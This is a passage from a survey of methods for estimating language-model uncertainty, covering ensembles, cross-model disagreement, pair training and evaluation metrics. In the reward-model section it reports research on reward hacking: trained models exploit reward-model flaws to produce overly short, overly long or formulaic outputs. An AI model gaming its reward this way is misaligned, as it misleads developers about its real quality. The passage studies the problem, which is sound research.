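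Balabanov and Linander tracked how disagreement between copies changed during training. They fine-tuned adapters for Mistral 7B on CommonsenseQA, with 3.4 million trainable parameters per copy, and found that five copies had about the same loss as twenty. The loss was lowest after the third pass through the data. By the sixth pass the copies were overfitting and had become more confident, including on questions they got wrong. But nearly all the wrong answers to CommonsenseQA questions now had high mutual information, so a user could have filtered them out. This is probably because overfitting makes each copy more confident, but in different answers when the training data don't determine the answer. Balabanov and Linander show this in plots and give no detection score, so the result is hard to compare with other methods.

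The pattern was different on science and mathematics exams, which the copies had not trained on. Many of the wrong answers there had high entropy but low mutual information, even after ten passes, meaning that the copies were unsure in the same way. Balabanov and Linander connect this to the original model's weakness in these subjects. The copies were fine-tuned on everyday reasoning, which would not make their predictions about physics diverge.

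### Errors that every copy inherits

A short calculation shows what shared pretraining does to an ensemble. Suppose that several copies estimate a number, and the error of copy m is

s + u_m

where s is the same for every copy and u_m belongs to copy m alone. Let s have a variance of 9 and each u_m a variance of 1, with all of them independent and zero on average. The difference between the first two copies is

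(s + u₁) − (s + u₂) = u₁ − u₂

The shared error s cancels in the difference between any two copies, so comparing copies cannot detect it. Averaging does not remove it either. The error of the mean of M copies is s plus the average private error, and the expected square of that error is 9 + 1/M.

| Number of copies | Expected squared error of their mean | Expected variance between copies |
|---|---|---|
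| 2 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 9.05 | 1 |
| No limit | 9 | 1 |

Someone who takes the standard deviation between copies as the typical error will expect to be off by about 1, but the mean is off by about 3. Adding more copies only makes her more confident in the wrong figure. The errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.9, so by Kish's formula for correlated estimates, even an unlimited number of copies provides only as much information as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, independent ones.

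Disagreement could still show which questions need checking. Suppose the shared and private error variances are 9 and 1 on hard questions, and 0.9 and 0.1 on easy ones. Disagreement then greatly understates the total error on both, but it still ranks the hard questions as more uncertain. How useful it is therefore depends on whether private errors tend to be large where shared errors are large. Researchers have measured this most directly with reward models.

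### Reward models that err together

A *reward model* scores how much people would like a response, and developers use the scores to train language models. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. If the two responses get scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the second is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁)))

A language model trained against these scores can learn to produce responses that the reward model overrates, which researchers call *reward hacking*. A warning that a score is unreliable would therefore be useful.

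Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tried to get such a warning from fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. Each copy had its own random final layer and was trained on a random half of the training data, which consisted of pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The main model had 417 million parameters.

Gleave and Irving first used the ensemble to select 4,096 pairs for people to label, favouring those on which the copies disagreed. This worked no better than selecting pairs at random. To find out why, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities, so they could calculate exactly how far each prediction was from the truth. The rank correlation between this error and the copies' disagreement was at most 0.36, and it rose modestly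 with more copies and larger models. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated overall, but the copies' disagreement was a weak indicator of which predictions were bad.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the copies were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, but did not test this. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Helping or Herding?* by pretraining five models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with five further seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

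Scores from different reward models may not be directly comparable, because the formula above uses only the difference between two scores. One model might give a pair of responses 1 and 3 while another gives them 101 and 103, and both would predict the same preference. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that keeps the two scores in each training pair centred near zero. Without it, much of the apparent disagreement between models could come from constant offsets that don't affect their predictions.

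On responses like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. They differed more when they scored a response that one model had rated highest in a batch of up to 64. Models from the same pretraining run as that model gave the response higher scores than models from other runs, and this gap did not disappear with size. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries or chat responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. In terms of the calculation above, changing the pretraining seed turns part of the shared error into private error, which an ensemble can detect and partly average out.

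Eisenstein and colleagues then used ensembles of five reward models to select responses and to train language models. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds generalised better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and both did better than single reward models, but neither eliminated reward hacking. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused formulaic formats. Every reward model in the ensemble had learned to prefer these outputs, presumably because all of them had learned from the same human judgements, whatever their seeds.

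### Two answers from each of five models

Models from different developers differ in their data and training methods as well as their seeds, and a user can query them without training anything. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, an April 2026 paper by Hamidieh and colleagues, tests whether it is better to draw ten samples from one model or to divide them among five. The five were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Granite 3.0, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

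The method turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar two answers are by comparing their lists. It then calculates two quantities for the model whose answer the user wants to check:

- *Self-inconsistency* is 1 minus the average similarity among that model's own answers.
- *Cross-model disagreement* is that same average minus the average similarity between the model's answers and the whole set's.

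Suppose a model gives the same answer every time, so its self-similarity is 1, and its average similarity to the whole set's answers is 0.6. Its self-inconsistency is 0 and its cross-model disagreement is 0.4, for a sum of 0.4. In general, self-similarity cancels and the sum is 1 minus the similarity to the set, so the combined score measures how far a model's answers are from the whole set's.

Hamidieh and colleagues used the first 100 prompts from each of ten tasks. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, graded the answers against reference answers. The table gives each measure's score at detecting wrong answers, averaged over the five models (random guessing scores 0.5).

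| Task | Self-inconsistency, ten answers from one model | Cross-model disagreement, two answers from each of five | Sum, two answers from each of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, in conversation) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German-English translation | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| XSum (summaries) | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
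| NQ-open (web users' questions) | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (partly ambiguous questions) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The sum did better than self-inconsistency on every task. It scored 0.746 against 0.707 with all tasks and models pooled. Disagreement alone was close to guessing on half the tasks, so it works best as an addition to repeated sampling.

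Some of the largest gains were calculated from very few errors. On CoQA and translation, each model made between three and nine mistakes in a hundred answers, so a few different mistakes could have changed the scores a lot. The HotpotQA result is more reliable because each model got between 29 and 42 questions wrong. The sampling settings may also have favoured the mixed set. Hamidieh and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and discarded the least likely tokens, which makes one model's answers look more consistent than its probabilities imply.

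Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement best separates wrong answers from right ones when repeated sampling gives no warning. They sorted all the answers by self-inconsistency and divided them into thirds. The separation was strongest in the most self-consistent third and weakened as self-inconsistency rose. Among the most self-consistent 5% of answers, the wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model disagreement. Earlier methods saved money by querying a second model only when the first model's samples varied. These results suggest querying it when the samples agree, because that is where confident errors occur.

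More samples from one model did not make up the difference. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, twenty answers from one model scored 0.77 on average, while a single answer from each of five models scored 0.89. The size of this advantage is uncertain, because two answers from each model scored 0.87 in this comparison but 0.82 in the main results for the same task. Noisy copies of a single model, similar to the noise injection Liu and colleagues tested, sometimes helped too, but less than models from other developers.

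The practical gains are smaller. On HotpotQA, the models were right about 63% of the time. Discarding the 20% of answers with the highest self-inconsistency raises accuracy on the rest to 66%, and discarding the 20% with the highest combined score raises it to 69%. On school mathematics and TruthfulQA, the combined score was slightly worse than self-inconsistency by this measure.

### Where disagreement misleads

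Cross-model disagreement worked best on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right. Across tasks, its score had a correlation of 0.72 with the overlap in the questions they answered correctly. Disagreement identifies errors only if correct answers match and wrong ones differ. A German sentence has a limited number of good translations, so a translation unlike all the others is probably bad. But a news article has many good summaries, so two models can write very different ones without either being wrong.

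A strong model can also look suspect because weaker models disagree with it. Llama 3.1 was the most accurate of the five on school mathematics, with 69% right, but adding disagreement lowered its detection score from 0.73 to 0.63. It usually disagreed with the set more when it was right than when it was wrong. On TriviaQA, however, the smaller models still improved error detection for Qwen2.5 32B. Results on that task were better when the second model was larger and more capable, but then the user might do better to take the second model's answer.

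Hamidieh and colleagues also tested two commercial models, both since replaced by much stronger ones, on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Adding disagreement raised the detection score from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025).

The extra time needed to sample several models depends on the equipment. In a test on TriviaQA with one graphics processor, generating ten answers per question took 244 seconds with one model and 392 seconds with five models giving two answers each. The five models took longer mostly because the program had to load each one in turn. With five processors, they finished in 78 seconds.

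### When different developers' models make the same mistake

The method uses the average of the available models as a proxy for the truth. If all five models have learned the same misconception, they agree, and the combined score is low. Developers train on much of the same public text, so this should happen fairly often. It may be one reason for the poor results on TruthfulQA, although Hamidieh and colleagues attribute them to questions with several valid answers.

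In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models err together, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random from three wrong options would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed.

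Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the researchers used a similarity measure that accounts for accuracy. By this measure, too, models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Models acting as judges also favoured models similar to themselves, which is a reason to be cautious about having one model check another.

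These findings are compatible with an earlier figure from Tan and colleagues, who found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's unanimous errors. Their figure includes questions that the Llama model got right or answered inconsistently, while the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can correct many of the first one's errors and still tend to repeat the rest.

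An example shows how much this weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and they agree on an answer. If their errors are independent and they choose among the wrong options at random, they are both right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%. The shared answer is therefore right with a probability of

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.013) ≈ 0.98

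Now suppose that they are both wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and that their wrong answers match 60% of the time. They are then both right on 72% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.2%, so the probability is

0.72 / (0.72 + 0.072) ≈ 0.91

Agreement between the two models is still useful because it raises the probability that the answer is correct from 0.80 to 0.91. But the shared answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the models' errors were independent. If errors become more similar as models improve, a threshold set using older models will give too much weight to agreement between newer ones.

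### Small draft models as stand-ins

Running five full-sized models for every question takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have looked for smaller substitutes. Many services already run a small *draft model* alongside a large one to save time. The draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them in a single run. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses several draft models in place of full-sized ensemble members.

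If q₁ to q_K are the drafts' distributions over the next token, q̄ is their average, and p is the large model's prediction averaged over its plausible versions, then

average KL(q_k‖p) = average KL(q_k‖q̄) + KL(q̄‖p)

The first term on the right is the mutual information among the drafts, and the second is the distance between their average prediction and the large model's. Suppose there are two possible tokens, and two drafts give the first one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, while the large model gives it 0.8. The mutual information is 0.10 nats. The drafts' average is 0.7, which is 0.03 nats from the large model's prediction, so the estimate is 0.13 nats.

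The formula is exact, but using it to estimate the large model's uncertainty requires assuming that the drafts vary as plausible versions of the large model would. To make this more likely, Park and colleagues trained six 3-billion-parameter Llama drafts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to school mathematics problems, using different parts of the data for different drafts. They then added random noise to three copies of the large model and compared the estimates with the spread among those copies. Training the drafts on different data reduced the typical error of the estimates by 38%, from 0.327 to 0.204, while training them all on the same data reduced it by only 3%.

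Although training brought the drafts closer to the spread among noisy copies, it did not improve how well they detected wrong answers. The trained drafts scored 0.784 and the untrained ones 0.785, compared with 0.782 for a method that runs noisy versions of the large model itself.

Whether the method saves computation also depends on the size of the drafts. Running six 3-billion-parameter drafts and the large model once takes about 8% more computation than running the large model three times. With 1-billion-parameter drafts, the method takes 42% less and scores 0.778. Park and colleagues describe the overhead as close to nothing for services that already keep drafts in memory, but a service that uses one draft would still have to run five more.

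Drafts trained on a large model's answers are likely to learn its mistakes. If the large model always dates the Battle of Naseby to 1643, training on its answers teaches every draft the same wrong date. Small drafts may also disagree on questions that the large model reliably answers correctly, which would cast doubt on a right answer.

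## Training one network to report what it does not know

The methods so far compare several models, or several versions of one. It would be simpler to train a single network to report how much it does not know along with its answer. This cannot be done with the usual training data, which has one recorded answer per question, because no scoring rule applied to single answers reliably rewards an accurate report. Training on two independent answers to the same question can work, although the published experiments use very small networks.

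### Why single answers reward false certainty

Some researchers have trained networks to output a *second-order distribution*, which assigns probabilities to probabilities. For a coin, it gives the probability of each possible chance of heads. A wider distribution means that the network is less certain about that chance.

A common loss for such networks penalises each chance of heads in the report against the recorded toss, then averages the penalties. Bengs and colleagues showed in 2022 that this rewards false certainty. Suppose a coin has landed heads in two of three tosses. A Bayesian who started by treating every chance of heads as equally likely would now have a wide distribution with a mean of 0.6. If she reports this distribution, her average loss on those three tosses under the logarithmic penalty is 0.75. Reporting with certainty that the chance is 2/3 gives a loss of 0.64, the lowest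 possible.

The same happens with any number of tosses. After a single toss that lands heads, the best-scoring report is that the coin certainly lands heads every time. Spreading the report over several values always raises the penalty, because the values that fit the tosses worse add more to it than the values that fit them better take away.

Developers often add a second penalty, of strength λ, for reports that differ from the uniform distribution. This penalty prevents complete certainty, but λ largely determines how uncertain the report is. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the reported uncertainty on a scale from 0 (one value is certain) to 9.97 (all values are equally likely). With λ at 0.00001, the uncertainty was zero after both 10 and 100,000 tosses. With λ at 1, it was 8.19 after 100 tosses. With λ at 10, it took 1,000 tosses to reach 8.19.

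Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) then proved that no loss can work if it meets either of two broad conditions, which together do not quite cover every loss. A shorter argument covers them all by comparing the fair coin with the trick coin, which has either two heads or two tails. As far as the forecaster can tell, a single toss of either coin lands heads with a probability of one half, so any given report has the same expected loss for both coins, whatever the loss function. But the honest report is "certainly fair" for one coin and "always heads or always tails" for the other, so no loss can make each of them the single best report for its own coin.

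Bengs and colleagues conclude that a learner's epistemic uncertainty must come from a prior. Learning it from data would require a sample of true probabilities, which nobody observes. However, their results concern losses that score each outcome separately.

### Scoring two answers together

Johnson and colleagues train a network on pairs of real answers drawn independently for the same question. The network predicts the first answer from the question alone, and the second from the question and the first answer. They compare this to letting a student peek at someone else's answer, which doesn't help if the student already knows the subject.

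Over two tosses, the forecasts for the two coins are no longer the same:

| Outcome | Fair coin | Trick coin |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The ordinary logarithmic penalty now favors the right forecast for each coin. On every pair of tosses of the trick coin, a network loses log 4, or 1.39, if it treats the tosses as independent, but only log 2, or 0.69, if it predicts that they will match.

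Let p(y) be the probability that the network gives to an answer y, and p(y given y) the probability it gives to y as the second answer after seeing y as the first. Johnson and colleagues estimate the variance of the true probability as

p(y) × (p(y given y) − p(y))

For the fair coin this is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the trick coin it is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The trick coin's true chance of heads is 0 or 1, so it is 0.5 away from the forecast, and 0.25 is the square of that distance. For the earlier bag of coins with 90% and 10% chances of heads, seeing one head raises the probability of another from 0.5 to 0.82. The formula gives 0.5 × (0.82 − 0.5) = 0.16, which is the square of 0.4, the distance between each coin's true chance and the forecast.

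The formula works because two independent answers to the same question both equal y with probability p\*(y)², where p\*(y) is the true probability of y. If a network cannot distinguish certain questions, its best prediction is the average of p\*(y)² over those questions. Subtracting the square of the average p\*(y) gives the variance of p\*(y) across them.

### What the theorem guarantees

Johnson and colleagues prove that if a network's forecasts of pairs of answers are calibrated, its variance estimates are correct. The forecasts are calibrated if, among all the questions that get the same joint forecast, each pair of answers occurs as often as forecast. The estimated variance then equals the average squared difference between the network's probability and the true one over those questions. Conversely, any calibrated set of probabilities and variances corresponds to exactly one calibrated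 forecast of pairs.

This gives error bars for the forecast. For any β between 0 and 1, the true probability differs from the forecast by √(variance/β) or more for at most a fraction β of the questions. If a network gives heads a probability of 0.5 with a variance of 0.0005, setting β = 0.05 shows that at least 95% of such coins have a true probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem assumes nothing about the form of the true distribution, but it does require the two answers to be independent draws from the same distribution, and new questions to come from the same source as those used to calibrate the network. It also requires that nobody select questions using information that the network's forecasts leave out. For example, the guarantee could fail for a user who asks only about obscure battles.

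The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose a network answers a hundred questions, each with one right answer, and gives each of its answers a probability of 0.99. It gets 99 right, but wrongly dates the Battle of Naseby to 1643. The variance for each question is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01. This is correct for the group, but it does not show that the Naseby answer is the wrong one.

When a question is known to have one right answer, the second answer in a pair always matches the first, so p(y given y) is 1 and the formula reduces to p(1 − p), which can be computed from a calibrated probability without pairs. Pair training is useful when the network isn't given information about whether a question has one right answer or several.

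The "truth" in the theorem is whatever process supplies the answers. If two people learned the date of Naseby from the same faulty textbook, both will answer 1643. A network trained on their answers could report no gap even though that date is wrong.

Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, but pairs also provide a way to check them. For a yes-or-no question, write each answer as 1 or 0 and calculate

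(first answer − p) × (second answer − p)

On average, this product equals the squared distance between p and the true probability. With a forecast of 0.5, the product is always 0.25 for the trick coin. For the fair coin, it is 0.25 when the tosses match and −0.25 when they differ, so it averages zero. Johnson and colleagues use held-out pairs this way to widen a network's error bars until they are valid, even if the network is badly calibrated. Their demonstration used a million pairs.

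### Experiments with images, digits and a frozen lake

The main test used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. Johnson and colleagues trained their model on half the images, using two random labels at a time, and tested it on the other half. They trained the other methods on the same labels as separate examples. In a harder version, they added categories and scrambled the centre of each image.

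The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual error, both summed over the categories. SNGP is a network design that accounts for how far an input is from the training examples.

| Method | Estimate | Actual error | Estimate, harder version | Actual error, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, using p(1 − p) | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
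| Pair training, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pair training, SNGP network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its members disagreed no more than before. Pair training tracked the change closely, with little or no loss of accuracy. These tests used images similar to the training images, so they do not show how well pair training works on unfamiliar ones.

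A second experiment used text. Johnson and colleagues trained a language model with 19 million parameters on requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The answers were random true statements, for instance that the digit is even or how to spell it. Because there are many acceptable answers, each has a low probability even when the model has learned the digit. They therefore used a ratio as the measure of confidence:

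p(y) / p(y given y)

A ratio of 1 means that seeing the answer did not change its probability. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, "Sure, that's six" had a probability of 0.8% at first and 3.2% after the model saw the same sentence as a first answer, so the ratio is 0.8/3.2, or 0.25. For a calibrated model, the share of answers that the true source would never give is provably at most one minus the average ratio, or 75% for answers like this one.

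The bound held for most groups of answers. Filtering by the ratio left a share of false statements similar to or lower than the share left by filtering by an answer's probability or by how many samples shared its meaning. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and for a few malformed answers it was about 10,000. Predictions of pairs of whole sentences are evidently much harder to calibrate than predictions of pairs of labels.

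In a third experiment, a model with 85 million parameters learned from expert demonstrations to cross a grid containing a frozen lake. The experts could always see which part of the lake was unsafe, but the model could see it only half the time. When the unsafe part was hidden from the model, rejecting routes with a low ratio left only the routes around the lake.

*Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) extends pair training to numerical answers, where the predicted correlation between the two answers measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

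### More than two answers

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, generalise the method from two answers to any number, k. Two answers reveal the mean and variance of the true probabilities in a group of questions, but not their full distribution. For example, imagine two bags of coins:

- In the first, half the coins land heads 25% of the time and half 75% of the time.
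- In the second, three-quarters of the coins are fair, one-eighth always land heads and one-eighth always land tails.

The coins' probability of heads has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0625 in both bags, so two tosses per coin can't distinguish the bags. Yet the average entropy of a coin is 0.81 bits in the first bag and 0.75 bits in the second. Four tosses per coin would distinguish them, because four heads in a row come up 16.0% of the time in the first bag and 17.2% in the second.

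The paper calls a network *higher-order calibrated* if it correctly predicts the whole distribution of true probabilities in each group. In the usual entropy split, the average member entropy then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the group, and the mutual information equals the average divergence of the true distributions from their mean. This answers part of Wimmer and colleagues' criticism, since an ordinary ensemble guarantees neither equality. For yes-or-no questions, two answers per question are enough if one measures spread by p(1 − p) instead of entropy.

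Ahdritz and colleagues also describe a version that requires no retraining. They group questions by an ordinary network's predictions, then collect k answers to each of a sample of questions from every group. The observed mixture of answers becomes the network's second-order prediction for that group. On CIFAR-10H, they sorted images into 100 groups by predicted category and confidence. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k grew, and using more than two answers per image clearly helped. The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close-up, which people could still identify easily, while those with the largest aleatoric share were mostly blurry or ambiguous.

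The number of possible results grows quickly with k. With ten categories, there are 55 sets of two labels and 92,378 sets of ten. Open-ended text has far more than ten possible answers, so applying this method to a language model would probably require grouping answers by meaning first.

*Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a related standard that requires reported epistemic uncertainty to match how widely predictions scatter around the truth. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, and methods with similar accuracy differed substantially in how well they met it.

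### Small add-on networks

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to produce joint predictions without paired answers. The method attaches a small network, called an *epinet*, to a larger, already trained network. The epinet takes the larger network's internal features and a list of random numbers as input, and adds a correction to the output scores. Each list acts as an ensemble member. Using the same list for several questions gives a joint prediction of their answers.

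The correction is the sum of a fixed random network and a trainable one. Where there are training examples, the trainable part learns to offset the fixed part, so all the lists lead to similar predictions. Elsewhere the fixed part still affects the predictions, so they differ from list to list.

On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, this method gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, while using fewer parameters in total than two of those networks. Accuracy on single images hardly changed. Osband and colleagues also prove that a network can predict single answers well and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing, but that good joint predictions lead to nearly optimal decisions.

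Epinets still face the obstacle that Bengs and colleagues described. Training averages an ordinary single-answer loss over the random lists, which by itself rewards false certainty. The fixed network keeps the predictions different across lists, and the designer chooses its scale. In Johnson and colleagues' image test, an epinet estimated its squared error at 0.015 when the actual figure was 0.071. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, add that most tests of epinets used simple classification tasks and models with at most 100 million parameters, and that they had limited success elsewhere.

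### Reading the hidden activations

Language models may already distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty internally, even though their output probabilities do not. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, while "Vänern is" has many.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this using a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. They selected tokens on which a small model was uncertain, with an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain of the token, and aleatoric if the larger model was about as uncertain. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the small model's activations alone.

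With LLaMA 7B as the small model and LLaMA 30B as the larger one, the probes scored 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles, where guessing would score 0.5. A threshold on the small model's entropy scored 0.54. The same probes scored 0.82 on computer code and 0.79 on European parliamentary debates, so they had learned more than patterns specific to Wikipedia. With Pythia, another family of open models, the score on code was only 0.67.

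These scores come from an easier version of the task that leaves out intermediate cases. When the researchers included those cases, accuracy fell from over 85% to about 75% in one comparison. The larger model also has gaps, and the test treats any misconception the two models share as true. The test covers only tokens on which the small model is uncertain, so it excludes confident errors. Tomov and colleagues found that probes do much worse on questions with several right answers, which is another reason for caution.

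A second test needs no training and resembles pair prediction. The researchers put a copy of the prompt, completed with one of the small model's guesses, before the original prompt. The model should tend to copy the guess if it lacked knowledge, and be less affected by it if many continuations were suitable. The test scored between 0.61 and 0.71 with LLaMA models but was close to chance with Pythia. It also depended on a separator marking the two copies as different documents. Ordinary pretraining may therefore teach a model a weak form of what pair training teaches directly.

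### Where second answers could come from

A second answer is easy to get when several doctors can read the same X-ray or several people can answer the same survey question, but impossible when the answer is a patient's outcome, which happens only once. Collecting second answers also reduces the number of questions covered. With a fixed total of 10,000 answers, two answers per question cover 5,000 questions instead of 10,000. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues list the best way to make this trade-off as an open problem.

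They also suggest using a large model as a teacher, because it can answer the same question any number of times. But a student trained on these answers learns how far its own answers are from the teacher's rather than from the facts, and, like draft models, it inherits the teacher's mistakes.

Web text contains many answers to popular questions, but people copy answers from one page to another. A copied answer matches its source even when the question has several right answers, so a network trained on such pairs would overestimate its ignorance. If all the pages repeat one error, the network would underestimate its ignorance.

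Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning, which would need far fewer of them than pretraining. No one appears to have published a test of this on a large general-purpose language model. In the closest work, *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) fine-tune language models on sequences of answers from the same source, such as one student's answers to many test questions or one person's answers to an opinion poll, to predict each answer from the earlier ones. They count uncertainty as epistemic if enough answers from the same source would remove it, and as aleatoric otherwise. The model then chooses the question whose answer should reduce epistemic uncertainty most. In tests on student assessment, opinion polls and the game of twenty questions, this worked better than other ways of choosing questions.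 However, it measures what a model has yet to learn about one person, rather than gaps in its knowledge of history or medicine.

Other recent work trains models to state their uncertainty without a second answer from outside the model. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) measure how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning, convert this into a calibrated score, and use reinforcement learning to train the model to state that score. The user gets an estimate without drawing repeated samples, and in the paper's tests the trained models were better calibrated than the alternatives. But the score depends only on the spread of the samples, so it cannot flag a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

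## How to test whether an uncertainty estimate works

Any of these methods will give an answer an uncertainty score, even when the score is uninformative. Most papers test the score by checking whether wrong answers get higher uncertainty than right ones. This is a sensible first test, but a measure can pass it on trivia questions and still fail on unfamiliar subjects or on questions with several right answers.

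### Ranking wrong answers above right ones

The standard score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher estimated uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model answers eight questions, and its sampled answers have these entropies:

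| Entropy | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | wrong | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | wrong |

Three wrong answers and five right ones make 15 pairs. The first wrong answer has higher entropy than all five right ones, and the second has higher entropy than four. The third is a confident error, with lower entropy than three right answers and the same entropy as two. Each tie counts as half a point, so the third adds one point. The AUROC is (5 + 4 + 1) / 15, or 0.67.

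The score depends on the mix of questions. Adding ten easy questions that the model always answers correctly, with zero entropy, would raise it to 0.78, though the measure would be no better at sorting the original eight.

AUROC also uses only the order of the numbers, so it cannot show whether a stated confidence of 90% means being right 90% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that good calibration, in turn, does not show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A system that always reports its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. They tested a Qwen reasoning model on hard factual questions. Using agreement among 16 samples as the confidence gave an AUROC of 0.825, but that confidence typically differed from the actual accuracy by 25 percentage points.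 Asking the model to state a probability gave an AUROC of 0.559 and a typical difference of 78 points.

Mistakes in grading distort the score too. If half the answers are wrong and the grader mislabels a random share e of all answers, then

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 10% of the labels are wrong, an uncertainty measure with a true score of 0.90 appears to score 0.82. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that collecting more questions does not remove this bias, and that it is absent only when the measure performs at chance.

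Random grading mistakes pull every method's score towards 0.5. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) describes a worse case, in which the same irrelevant feature affects both the uncertainty measure and the grader. For example, if a grader tends to mark long answers as wrong, a measure that rises with length will seem to detect errors. This shared bias can change which method appears best. Checking a sample of the grades by hand, with long and short answers counted separately, is a simple precaution.

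### Declining to answer the most uncertain questions

A user may care less about ranking than about how many errors remain if the system declines to answer when its uncertainty is high. To measure this, a tester sorts the answers by uncertainty, discards them starting with the most uncertain, and records the error rate among the rest.

In the example above, the error rate starts at 3/8, or 38%. Discarding the three most uncertain answers cuts it to 20%. Discarding two more raises it to 33%, because the confident error is now one of the three answers left.

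The *prediction rejection ratio* turns the whole curve into one number:

(average accuracy with this ranking − average accuracy with random discarding) / (average accuracy with a perfect ranking − average accuracy with random discarding)

Averaged over every level of discarding, from none to six of the eight answers, the scores are 0.70 for this ranking, 0.625 for random discarding and 0.88 for a perfect ranking. The ratio is therefore (0.70 − 0.625) / (0.88 − 0.625), or about 0.29. A ratio of 0 means the ranking does no better than chance, and 1 means it discards every wrong answer before any correct one.

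The ratio is useful for comparing methods, but it does not show the error rate a user would face. A model that is wrong on 5% of questions can have the same ratio as one that is wrong on 40%. Anyone planning to use a threshold should therefore look at the curve, choose the threshold on one set of questions, and measure the error rate on another.

### Unfamiliar and unanswerable questions

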